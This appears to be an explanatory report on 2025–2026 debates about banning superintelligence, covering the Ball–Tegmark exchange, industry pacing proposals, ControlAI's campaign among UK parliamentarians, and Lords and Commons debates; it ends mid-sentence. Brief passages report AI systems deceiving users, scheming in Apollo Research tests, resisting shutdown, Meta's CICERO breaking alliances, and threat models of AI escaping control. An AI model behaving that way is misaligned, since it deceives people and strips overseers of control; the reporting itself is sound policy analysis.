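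Ball observed that Tegmark was now describing a licensing regime, and Tegmark agreed that he had modelled it on the rules for other technologies. Ball then argued that licensing would not work either. He said aviation regulators check specific facts about a plane's parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, and do not demand proof that the plane will never crash. Nobody, he said, has a comparable list of checks for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark replied that a regulator can set an acceptable failure rate and leave the engineering to the company, as with nuclear reactors. That works when engineers can estimate the rate. But there is no record of failures for systems more capable than their makers, so a company might be unable to produce a credible estimate. A strict regulator would then refuse every application, which would amount to a ban.

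Ball worries more about politics than engineering. AI threatens many established interests, and an agency with the power to block it would come under pressure to protect them. He predicted that if the nine Supreme Court justices voted in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, they would unanimously say no, and little harm would follow. But a panel of trade unions and other interested groups, told to consider jobs as well, might block a very useful model. Tegmark said he would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government. A single requirement would give lobbyists less room to influence decisions, at least until legislators added others.

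Ball would rather let standards develop from experience, as companies release products and courts award damages when someone is hurt. Tegmark asked whom a company would pay if everyone was dead, and Ball accepted that liability cannot deal with the largest risks. For those he prefers rules at physical bottlenecks, such as requiring firms that synthesise DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Screening could stop an engineered virus but would do much less about Tegmark's main concern, a system that has escaped its developer's control.

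### What the signers agreed on

Stuart Russell read the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense, which is close to Tegmark's licensing regime. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, instead read it as a "Stop AI" letter. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, by a couple who had held off from supporting earlier appeals to pause AI, explains that this one calls for a pause on superintelligence. Ball remarked at the end of the debate that Tegmark had spent little time defending the actual statement.

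He had a point, since licensing leaves out the public support that the statement also requires. Tegmark's light requirement would apply only before launch, whereas the statement covers development.

If nearly all specialists became convinced next year that one design was safe, Russell could accept it under his reading of the statement. A religious signer who believes that superintelligence offends human dignity could not, and would hope for the public to refuse. The two agree today because neither of the statement's conditions, expert consensus on safety and public support, has been met. Mowshowitz comes closest to the common ground when he interprets the statement as opposing any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under anything like present circumstances. All these signers endorsed that much, but their signatures are poor evidence of which bill any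 of them would support.

### One model under three rules

Imagine a company trains a model, M, and tests it against the leading specialists in 20 fields. M clearly beats them in 16, including mathematics, programming and virology. It loses in the other four, including managing multi-year projects.

M is not superintelligence by the statement's definition, because it does not outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The company has done nothing the signers asked governments to prohibit. If M had won in 19 fields, the answer would be unclear, and examiners could change the score by dividing the fields differently. If they split mathematics into five subjects and M beat the specialists in each, its score would rise from 16 out of 20 to 20 out of 24. Timing causes more trouble, because the company learns how good M is only after training it. A ban on development that depended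 on the test results would come too late, so officials would have to predict what each training run might produce. On Mowshowitz's reading, they might allow M but forbid the company to use M's programming skill to build a successor.

Under a safety-case rule, the number of fields does not matter. M knows more virology than any virologist, so the company must show that M will not help anyone make a weapon and that people can keep M under control. M might well fail even though it falls short of superintelligence, and a superintelligence could pass if the evidence persuaded the experts. Much depends on when the company has to apply. If the rule covers only release, the company can train M and use it internally for months without permission, and a model would help to design the next one during internal use.

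A computing-power limit applies regardless of a model's abilities. If the law allows at most 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in a training run, a company may not train model M, which needs 3 × 10²⁶. The main attraction of this approach is that inspectors can check chips and data centres without first agreeing on what intelligence is. But if engineers then find a training method four times as efficient, M needs only 0.75 × 10²⁶ operations and becomes legal. Readers raised this problem when the AI Futures Project announced *AI 2040*, a plan for slowing AI down. One wanted to restrict the publication of research, fearing that someone would discover how to run a superhuman system on modest hardware. Another estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing, in which case a limit would slow that progress too. How long a fixed limit stays useful depends heavily on which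 of them is right.

### Signing, declining and staying silent

Kokotajlo signed the October statement because he considered it "basically common sense", though he said it was not a detailed policy proposal. Mowshowitz and Nate Soares would each have written it differently, but both signed because they considered the differences small.

Some safety researchers who favour a ban have refused to do the same. The clearest account of their reasons concerns a separate short statement that its organisers circulated privately among researchers, most of them outside the leading companies. Several people agreed with it but declined. Some disliked an ambiguous word or wanted it to mention their main concern. Others thought experts should report facts and leave policy alone, did not consider themselves experts, or were reluctant to put themselves forward. Some could not support a ban that might never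 end.

The organisers replied that no short sentence can hold everyone's qualifications, and that signers can publish their own caveats. They pointed out that any ban can be repealed, but granted that one might outlast its usefulness, as some people think restrictions on nuclear power have. They accepted that a researcher whose views the sentence misrepresents has a good reason not to sign. One critic told them they should have asked researchers what they would be willing to sign before drafting anything.

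A more strategic worry is that a vague call for a ban makes narrower rules harder to win. Mowshowitz believes the 2023 pause letter did this kind of damage. In his view, it weakened the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that followed, and for years opponents used it to mock anyone who raised the danger by assuming they wanted an immediate pause. Ball prefers practical, incremental work. Some researchers who declined to sign thought the safety community has limited political capital and should save it until after a catastrophe.

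Campaigners answer that private agreement has no effect until it is public, and that opponents can meanwhile dismiss the view as fringe. They also argue that a catastrophe would not help much without preparation, because politicians in a crisis tend to take up ideas already in circulation. Neither side has measured these effects. Mowshowitz, who regrets welcoming the pause letter, signed the new statement because it leaves ordinary AI development alone. A year after the statement was published, even the heads of leading AI companies were proposing limits on AI, so it had not made milder requests impossible.

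### The rival requests of 2026

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group to which Kokotajlo belongs, published its plan in July 2026. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, calls a joint regulatory regime with China its "linchpin" in *Introducing Plan A*. Kokotajlo told Axios for *First look* (2026) that companies would disclose everything except their models' numerical weights, so that outsiders could check their work. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would still roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

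The plan would delay superintelligence but still aim to build it, with several companies in several countries working towards it slowly, whereas the October statement leaves open whether anyone should ever build it. The group also regards a longer ban, like the one in the draft treaty of November 2025, as a serious option that might even be better than its own plan.

Also in July, employees of the leading AI companies asked for something more modest in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which has 1,386 signatures. They want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research. These tools would let governments slow the research without committing anyone to do so.

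In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. In his second essay, published on 30 November, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI can improve AI and govern the pace of the whole field. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build AI safely.

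The speed limit falls far short of a prohibition. Amodei wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After learning of the 14-day wait, he raised the 50 km/h to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

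*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's more detailed objection. Amodei seems to think that a domestic slowdown could make the risk very small. Lifland's group expects that to take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it considers an international deal close to unavoidable. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would have America resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to control superintelligence, which no one can yet estimate with confidence.

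OpenAI published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, its chief executive and president, want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so the limits would control how superintelligence develops without ruling it out.

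The company suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. This at least provides a number, which the October statement does not, but skill at predicting text is only an indirect guide to whether people can control what a system does. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

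Ball had faulted the October statement for similar gaps. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees the same weakness in "pacing", writing that "no one knows what that means" and that every proposed mechanism has flaws. He still prefers pacing to a pause, which he thinks could leave the world in a worse position when development resumed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks who decides matters more. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and he does not want the industry to police itself. A government ban would meet that objection better than an agreement among companies, as long as the companies did not write the law.

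### Doubts about the danger itself

Some people think the argument rests on a mistaken premise. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that the loudest objection to the 2040 plan was that superintelligence is not coming any time soon, so nobody should make large sacrifices to delay it. Joshua Saxe, one of these sceptics, wondered why people had not learned from the failed prediction that AI would replace radiologists. The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in the title of his essay, *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*. If he is right, a campaign against superintelligence lends credibility to the story that the companies use to sell themselves.

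Ball expects AI to become very capable but puts the chance that it seizes control and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. He has heard no persuasive account of how extinction would happen. He thinks people who predict disaster picture AI as a meteor striking a society that does nothing in response. He said that someone shown today's tools five years earlier would have expected ruined elections and no more software engineers, but people adapted. He also doubts that AI self-improvement must run out of control, since people have long used iron to make better iron and computers to design better computers.

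Tegmark replied that humans took part in each of those loops and limited their speed. He compared a loop without humans to the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, and put the chance of losing control without regulation above 90%. He bases his case partly on a paper he wrote with students at MIT, which found that a popular proposal for controlling superintelligence failed 92% of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. That result is a reason to distrust one method, but it is far from enough to show a 90% chance of losing control. Ball's figure of 0.01% is also a judgement. Even a 0.01% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which would justify considerable precautions if they worked. His case against a ban therefore depends more on his belief that regulators would do great damage than on his confidence that AI is safe.

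Mowshowitz replies to people who think superintelligence is decades away that, if they are right, a ban confined to superintelligence would hardly affect anyone for years. That is persuasive if legislators can write a law that narrow, but Ball doubts they can.

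## How ControlAI recruited UK parliamentarians

By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had persuaded 125 British legislators to sign a statement. This was an achievement, because the group had started without contacts in Parliament, and staffers and MPs had warned it that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". But the statement did not mention a ban on superintelligence, so the signers agreed to much less than ControlAI wants.

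Most public information about the campaign comes from ControlAI or its allies. lgonza and a co-author published the most detailed assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They disclosed all this and invited criticism. Anyone can check the published names, but the reported number of meetings and success rate depend on ControlAI's own records.

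### The organisation and its plan

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, it is a private company limited by guarantee in Britain and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of non-profit that may lobby freely and does not have to publish its donors' names. It had 9 to 15 full-time staff during 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom worked on briefing British politicians.

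Public information about ControlAI's funding is patchy. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among its backers. The entry for ControlAI's Washington office in the German Bundestag's lobby register (2026) lists one large donor for February to December 2025, Secure Future Research, which gave between €110,001 and €120,000 for general purposes. That would not pay a dozen salaries, so the group must have had other income, perhaps through its British company. ControlAI's *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (April 2026) describes what the group could do with far more money and treats an international prohibition as essential.

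ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes a two-step method. First, campaigners design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. ControlAI's own proposals include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on dangerous abilities such as automated AI research and hacking, and a licensing system for advanced AI. Companies would also have to show, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden abilities. Second, campaigners brief every relevant person in a democracy, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants, journalists and civil society groups, and ask each to take a public position. Anyone can follow the plan without joining ControlAI.

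ControlAI, which tested its plan first in Britain, reasons that countries will accept the downsides of stopping superintelligence only if their leaders understand the danger. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), hopes for a group of countries that take superintelligence at least as seriously as nuclear war. Those countries would pass national bans, agree on international rules, and enforce them with inspections and sanctions.

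The British campaign mostly reached people outside government. From official disclosures covering the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. At the technology department, Google and its laboratory DeepMind had 37 such meetings, while everyone from outside the industry had 28 combined. They acknowledge that the comparison is not like-for-like, since ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, and that ministers have good reason to meet companies. ControlAI did brief the Prime Minister's office, but the campaign was shaped by the fact that a small group can get 45 minutes with a backbencher much more easily than with a secretary of state.

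### From a cold email to a meeting

Leticia García Martínez, an economist by training, leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. The group gave its first briefings in September 2024 and began approaching legislators systematically that November, according to her account *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Her earlier *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) explains that she started with politicians already interested in AI. That was slow, so she also wrote to people who had never shown any interest, and more of them agreed to meet than she had expected.

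She kept writing to legislators who did not answer. Parliamentarians receive far more mail than they can read, and she thinks success often depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She reports that nobody became angry and that some people thanked her. At the end of each meeting she tried to ask which colleagues might be interested, and if she could not reach them herself, she asked for an introduction.

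Two ControlAI staff usually attended each briefing. By February 2026 García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. MPs accounted for 42% of the total, peers for 35% and members of the devolved legislatures for 22%.

### What lawmakers knew and what persuaded them

García Martínez estimated in May 2025 that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she had met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mainly from using ChatGPT occasionally for simple tasks such as drafting a speech. Few had anyone who could research it for them. An MP typically has three to five staff, who spend much of their time helping constituents, and some peers have none. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project that posed unacceptable risks, because that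 was the board's job.

To address the lack of knowledge, she began with other people's authority. She handed legislators the one-sentence statement of 2023 with its list of signers, explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, and pointed out the heads of the leading AI companies. Some legislators remarked that even Bill Gates was on the list. She explained why these people were worried only after that. If she opened by saying that AI could cause human extinction, the legislator would ask how, and she would have to defend a startling claim as a stranger from a campaign group.

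She began by explaining that developers train AI on data without knowing exactly how it will behave. Many legislators were surprised to hear that when a system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. As evidence, she cited tests in which Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, found leading models capable of scheming. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, much as Tegmark later did when arguing against Ball.

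Some legislators suspected that company chiefs were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some employees had been willing to give up shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. She could also quote Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, who had said in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and had to be avoided at all costs.

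Politicians also wanted to know whether voters cared. In a YouGov poll that ControlAI helped design, 79% of people in Britain supported creating an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. These results fit the British statement well, since both are about regulation, but they don't measure support for a ban. Legislators also often asked to keep the newspaper articles that García Martínez brought with her.

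This is a campaigner's account of her own success, and nobody has published a systematic survey of the legislators she met. The account is still plausible, because legislators rely on experts for most technical subjects. But the approach can make expert opinion look more united than it is. Her published advice covers how to answer accusations of hype and doesn't cover how to answer a legislator who has read scientists who think the danger is imaginary.

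### Signing, appearing on the list and acting

After the explanation, ControlAI asked parliamentarians to sign. It kept the word "extinction" despite the early warnings, because García Martínez did not want to soften what leading experts had said. She later concluded from this that a campaign should need much more evidence to change its central message than to change a detail.

ControlAI's website named the parliamentarians who agreed, some with a photograph. Like the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI wanted to create common knowledge. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because they had no colleagues to point to. The number of supporters then grew steadily with each round of briefings. After 40 or 50 had joined, García Martínez found that supporters were introducing colleagues and meetings were easier to arrange.

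One legislator interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do, saying they could go home "very aware" and still have no idea. The person giving the briefing now suggests specific steps earlier in the conversation. ControlAI also used the page listing its supporters to seek a sponsor for a bill that it had drafted with parliamentary lawyers and presented to Downing Street. Supporters later spoke in debates, questioned ministers and tabled an amendment that ControlAI had helped to draft.

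### Emails from constituents

ControlAI also runs an online tool that helps people write to their representatives. Between December 2024 and January 2026, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used the group's tools to contact lawmakers, and constituents sent more than 160,000 messages about extinction risk from superintelligence.

Most of the messages probably went to American politicians. ControlAI's mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain, and lgonza and the co-author report that the British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May 2026. They estimate that those emails directly led five to ten parliamentarians to sign, which is one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails and at most 8% of those who signed. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI tells visitors that lawmakers support the campaign partly because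 they have received thousands of messages "from people like you". The estimate suggests that the emails' direct effect was small, and they can have done little to recruit peers, who have no constituents.

The emails' indirect effect may be larger. García Martínez believes they made MPs more aware of the issue and more willing to engage with it. But constituents began writing in large numbers only in the second half of 2025, when the list of supporters was already growing quickly for other reasons, so nobody can say with much confidence how many signatures the campaign would have gained without the emails.

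### What the statement commits a signer to

In the first of the British text's four sentences, signers report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority. Because this only reports what other people have said, a signer does not have to believe that AI could kill everyone, let alone that it probably will. ControlAI and its allies describe the signers as recognising the risk of extinction, and most of them probably do take it seriously, since people rarely repeat a warning they think is foolish.

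The second sentence praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, for boosting growth, innovation and public services. This makes the text easier for Labour MPs to accept, because their government had promised growth from AI. It also reflects ControlAI's position, since the group opposes superintelligence but not AI in general.

Signers make their boldest claim in the third sentence, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They say "would" rather than "could", and they make no exception for a system that its makers have shown to be safe. On this point the British text is stronger than the Future of Life Institute's statement, whose signers allow that scientists might one day agree that superintelligence can be built safely. The third sentence includes no definition of superintelligence, no prediction of when it will arrive and no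 proposed response to the danger.

The statement's only request is in its last sentence, where the signers say Britain can secure the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by keeping its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its manifesto, and a signer could support it and still oppose a prohibition.

The request also reflects a more optimistic view than ControlAI's own analysis. The group believes that superintelligence built anywhere could cause human extinction. If so, a British law could not protect Britain unless other countries passed similar ones. The statement does not mention other countries. This omission made it easier to sign, because a backbencher could ask ministers to keep a promise without explaining how to persuade the United States and China to stop.

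Signers did not endorse a pause, a treaty, ControlAI's draft bill or the rest of its plan, and did not promise to vote in any particular way. ControlAI's home page opens with the statement that prohibiting superintelligence can prevent extinction, then presents more than 125 lawmakers as supporters of "our campaign". A hurried visitor could easily conclude that all of them want a ban.

García Martínez acknowledges that the statement was meant to raise awareness and bring lawmakers together, and that her team turned to the case for a prohibition "in the foreseeable future" as lawmakers learned more. Some lawmakers came to support one. The supporter who called in LabourList for an AI bill to outlaw the pursuit of superintelligence had also signed a separate open letter proposing an international prohibition, and suggested that the AI Security Institute could enforce the law. In September 2026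 more than 70 MPs and peers signed another letter asking the prime minister to back a ban (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That letter is much better evidence of support for a prohibition than the original list, and fewer Westminster parliamentarians signed it.

### Counting the supporters

ControlAI announced on 9 December 2025 that more than 100 lawmakers had backed the campaign (Hersey, 2025, *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation*). The total had passed 110 by the end of January 2026 and reached 125 by 5 May, with 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In August 2026, ControlAI's home page still gave the total as "over 125".

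Growth had slowed well before then. In May 2025 García Martínez reported that one in three of the 70 or so lawmakers she had met had signed, which implies about 25 supporters. If so, the campaign gained roughly 11 a month until December, but only about five a month between December and May 2026. She described the message as spreading "faster and faster" in early 2026, which may be true of speeches and questions in Parliament but is not true of signatures. ControlAI may have run short of willing signers or put more effort into debates and legislation.

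lgonza and the co-author calculate that the supporters amount to 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That figure is too high. It implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the membership of the Commons and the Lords together, but the 125 supporters include 32 people who sit in neither. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had another 279 seats between them at the time. Adding those gives a share of about 7.4%. The 93 Westminster supporters were about 6.6% of that Parliament, and the other 32 were about 11.5% of the devolved legislatures.

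The success rate of about 48.5% applies only to politicians who met ControlAI and were not already supporters. It leaves out everyone who ignored the emails or declined to meet. ControlAI contacted lawmakers throughout Parliament, and those who agreed to a briefing were probably more open to the message than the rest. Dividing the 110 supporters by the "over 200 parliamentarians" in ControlAI's impact report for 2025 would not give a UK success rate either, because that number includes lawmakers in other countries.

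At the same rate, briefings cannot account for the whole list. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if every one had been with a different, undecided politician, 48.5% would give about 78 signatures. Some meetings were follow-ups, so the real number was probably lower. At least 40 or so supporters must have signed without a briefing first, perhaps because a colleague or constituent had persuaded them. This fits García Martínez's account of support spreading from one parliamentarian to another, and makes it less likely that the three or so staff were the sole cause.

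The campaign gained nearly eight supporters a month over the 16 months that lgonza and the co-author count from December 2024. The rate is just over six a month if counted from García Martínez's first briefings in September 2024. Either rate is fast for a team that size, and lgonza and the co-author rate the campaign among the fastest of the British campaigns they compared.

### Party, chamber and seniority

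ControlAI calls its supporters cross-party but does not list their parties. One version of its list has 120 names, consisting of 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The MPs are unevenly spread across the parties they stood for at the 2024 election.

| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | MPs on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
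| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| SDLP | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 | 100% |

More than half of the MPs who signed were Labour, but Labour also held most of the seats. Support was strongest in small parties of the centre and left that had no prospect of governing Britain. Three-quarters of the 20 MPs from the Greens, Plaid Cymru, the Scottish National Party, the SDLP and Alliance signed, compared with fewer than 5% of other MPs. The Labour signers include several frequent critics of the party leadership, such as John McDonnell, Nadia Whittome and Rachael Maskell. They were used to disagreeing with ministers in public, so signing was probably less of a risk for them than for a colleague hoping for promotion.

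Conservatives are the largest group among the signatories in the Lords, with about 17 of the 44 peers, although only three Conservative MPs signed. Peers do not face re-election, and party managers have less influence over their careers. The peers on the list also include two bishops and several crossbenchers, who belong to no party.

Among the devolved legislatures, 16 names came from the Scottish Parliament, nine from the Welsh Senedd and seven from the Northern Ireland Assembly. The Senedd had the highest share, with nine of its 60 members.

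The list includes several people who have held senior posts in government, among them Lord Browne, a former defence secretary; Sir John Whittingdale, a former culture secretary; Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland; and Lord Butler, who led the civil service under three prime ministers. Viscount Camrose was minister for AI in the last Conservative government, which chose not to pass a general AI law. City AM reported that he now wanted binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, including tests and off switches.

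Most of the prominent signatories had left government office or never held it, though Naomi Long was Northern Ireland's justice minister. By convention, members of the British government must support its policy in public, and in 2025 and early 2026 that policy was to leave AI mainly to existing regulators. This made it hard for the ministers who could have introduced the promised law to sign a statement asking for it.

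## Debates and an amendment in the UK Parliament

Between December 2025 and November 2026, ControlAI's supporters questioned ministers about superintelligence, secured debates on it and tabled an amendment to a government bill. Speaking in a debate is usually riskier for a politician than signing a statement, because opponents can reply immediately, but the debates could not bind the government.

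The table covers the first five occasions and leaves out ministers and MPs who only interrupted others. The last column counts speakers whom ControlAI lists as supporters, who campaign with the group, or who have publicly credited its help. The count is a minimum because Hansard, Parliament's official record, does not identify people who have signed ControlAI's statement.

| Date | Occasion | Secured by | Speakers | Known links to ControlAI |
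|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Commons debate, Westminster Hall | Iqbal Mohamed, independent | 15 | 1 |
| 8 January 2026 | Lords debate | Lord Fairfax, Conservative | 12 | 4 |
| 26 January 2026 | Lords question | Lord Hunt, Labour | 6 | 3 |
| 29 January 2026 | Lords debate | Lord Hunt, Labour | 10 | 2 |
| 3 February 2026 | Lords question | Baroness Berger, Labour | 7 | 2 |

Four of the five took place in the Lords, where members risk least by speaking. Only 25 of the roughly 800 peers spoke, making 35 contributions between them. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, spoke on all four occasions.

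### A Commons debate mostly about present harm

Iqbal Mohamed opened the December debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating room where MPs cannot vote. He was probably not a signer, because ControlAI's list includes no MP elected as an independent in 2024. He thanked PauseAI for help. ControlAI's staff watched from the public gallery, according to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament (2025).

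Mohamed warned that developers could lose control of their systems. One of his examples was CICERO, an AI that Meta trained to play the board game Diplomacy. It made alliances and broke them when that helped it win. He asked for an AI bill and a select committee on AI. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, replied that existing committees were examining the subject. She added that the technology secretary had promised to legislate where necessary but had not committed to an AI bill.

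Most of the other MPs used their three minutes to talk about harm AI already causes, such as sexual deepfakes, cloned voices in phone scams and chatbots that give dangerous advice to children. Mark Sewards, a Labour MP, described an online replica of himself that he had built to answer constituents. Strict limits on what it could say made it safer but much less useful, and he had shut it down that month. He wanted businesses to have room to experiment.

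Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, whose four MPs are all on ControlAI's list, asked for a prohibition. He said it had to be global, with the United States and China taking part, and should last until people could understand and control superintelligence. He challenged the government to bring both countries to another safety summit, as it had in 2023, and complained that later summits had put growth first.

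Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat, doubted that Parliament could regulate a technology at all. He compared doing so to regulating the wheel when the law should deal with the car, and wanted rules about how people use AI. But he said nobody can predict an AI system's answers, which makes it harder to write adequate rules for each use in advance. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, called the idea that hostile states would observe international rules on AI "naive at best and dangerous at worst". His objection is strong against Britain holding back alone, but Lake had asked for an agreement that included China. Lake did not explain how anyone would check that China was keeping to it.

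Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended regulation at the point of use and would not say when a bill might come. He answered Lake by listing Britain's work with the G7, the OECD, the United Nations and its allies, but did not address the prohibition or the summit.

### Lord Fairfax's three requests

Lord Fairfax of Cameron thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech on 8 January. A House of Lords Library briefing before the debate set out his question, which quoted the head of MI5 on AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". Fairfax wanted the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. These demands went well beyond ControlAI's statement, which asks only for binding regulation.

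Lord Goldsmith, another Conservative, also wanted a prohibition until people know how to control superintelligence. He suggested that controls on chips and data centres might help enforce one. The most advanced systems need specialised chips, which manufacturers can make only with very scarce machines. These chips go into huge data centres, including some in Britain. He asked who should be allowed to have the chips, and whether data centres should need an emergency shutdown mechanism, as nuclear power plants do.

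Two other supporters on ControlAI's list were more cautious and did not ask for a ban. Baroness Ritchie, who credited ControlAI's briefings, asked for an update on regulation. Viscount Camrose, the former AI minister, wanted an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and warned that national rules alone would not work.

Baroness Harding, a Conservative, suggested following the example of the committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which the government asked in 1982 to consider the ethics of research on human embryos. The committee proposed that scientists should not experiment on an embryo for longer than 14 days, at a time when they could keep one alive for only about two days. The limit has lasted for 40 years. Harding thought a similar inquiry could decide what people want from AI before engineers find out what it can do. This is a good argument for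 setting rules early, but Britain could regulate its own embryo laboratories and has no such power over AI companies abroad.

Two peers thought the debate should focus on other dangers. Baroness Bennett, a Green, was sceptical of what she called hype about human-level AI, and cited experts who doubt that language models will reach that level without some kind of physical body. She worried more about relying on AI when the electricity fails, as it had for 45,000 households in Berlin that week. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, feared that Britain was becoming dependent on American companies whose systems it could neither inspect nor stop using. Her example was a £240 million defence contract with the software company Palantir.

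Replying for the government, Lord Leong said that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 leading models and that its alignment project would spend up to £15 million on research into keeping advanced AI controllable. He did not directly answer any of Fairfax's three requests (Parallel Parliament, 2026). When Leong repeated that most AI should be regulated at the point of use, Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether that gave the developers of general systems a free pass. Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate. He said he personally thought one bill would struggle to cover everything, though Labour's manifesto had promised something much narrower.

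### The Lords divide over a moratorium

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised the subject twice in one week. On 26 January he asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, answered that people still disagree about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it. Clement-Jones pointed out that 18 months after the election there was neither a draft law nor the consultation that would precede one. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary on ControlAI's list, suggested that a lack of regulation can hold back innovation, and asked whether the existing regulators were adequate. Lloyd said the government was working to give them the expertise they needed, according to the transcript at Westminster Brief.

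Three days later Hunt led a debate on whether the government would propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligence. He thanked ControlAI for its support. He wanted development to go ahead only if it was safe and controllable, and argued that rivalry between countries need not prevent a deal. He said the nuclear powers had reached an arms agreement in the 1980s despite the Cold War, and more than 98% of countries have since ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said at Davos the week before that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined.

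Ten peers spoke besides the minister, and five favoured a moratorium or prohibition: Hunt, Clement-Jones, Baroness Foster, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford. Foster also wanted the government to acknowledge the risk of extinction as a national security priority. The bishop said that good decisions need wisdom and love as well as intelligence, and that a moratorium was the only safe course until machines could have those virtues and people could reliably shut them down.

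Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as a precedent, and claimed that every country had signed it within two years. That is wrong, since the last countries did not ratify it until 2009. The treaty is still an encouraging example of cooperation, but its slow ratification suggests that a worldwide ban could take much longer than he implied.

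The other five had different reasons for doubt, according to Parallel Parliament (2026):

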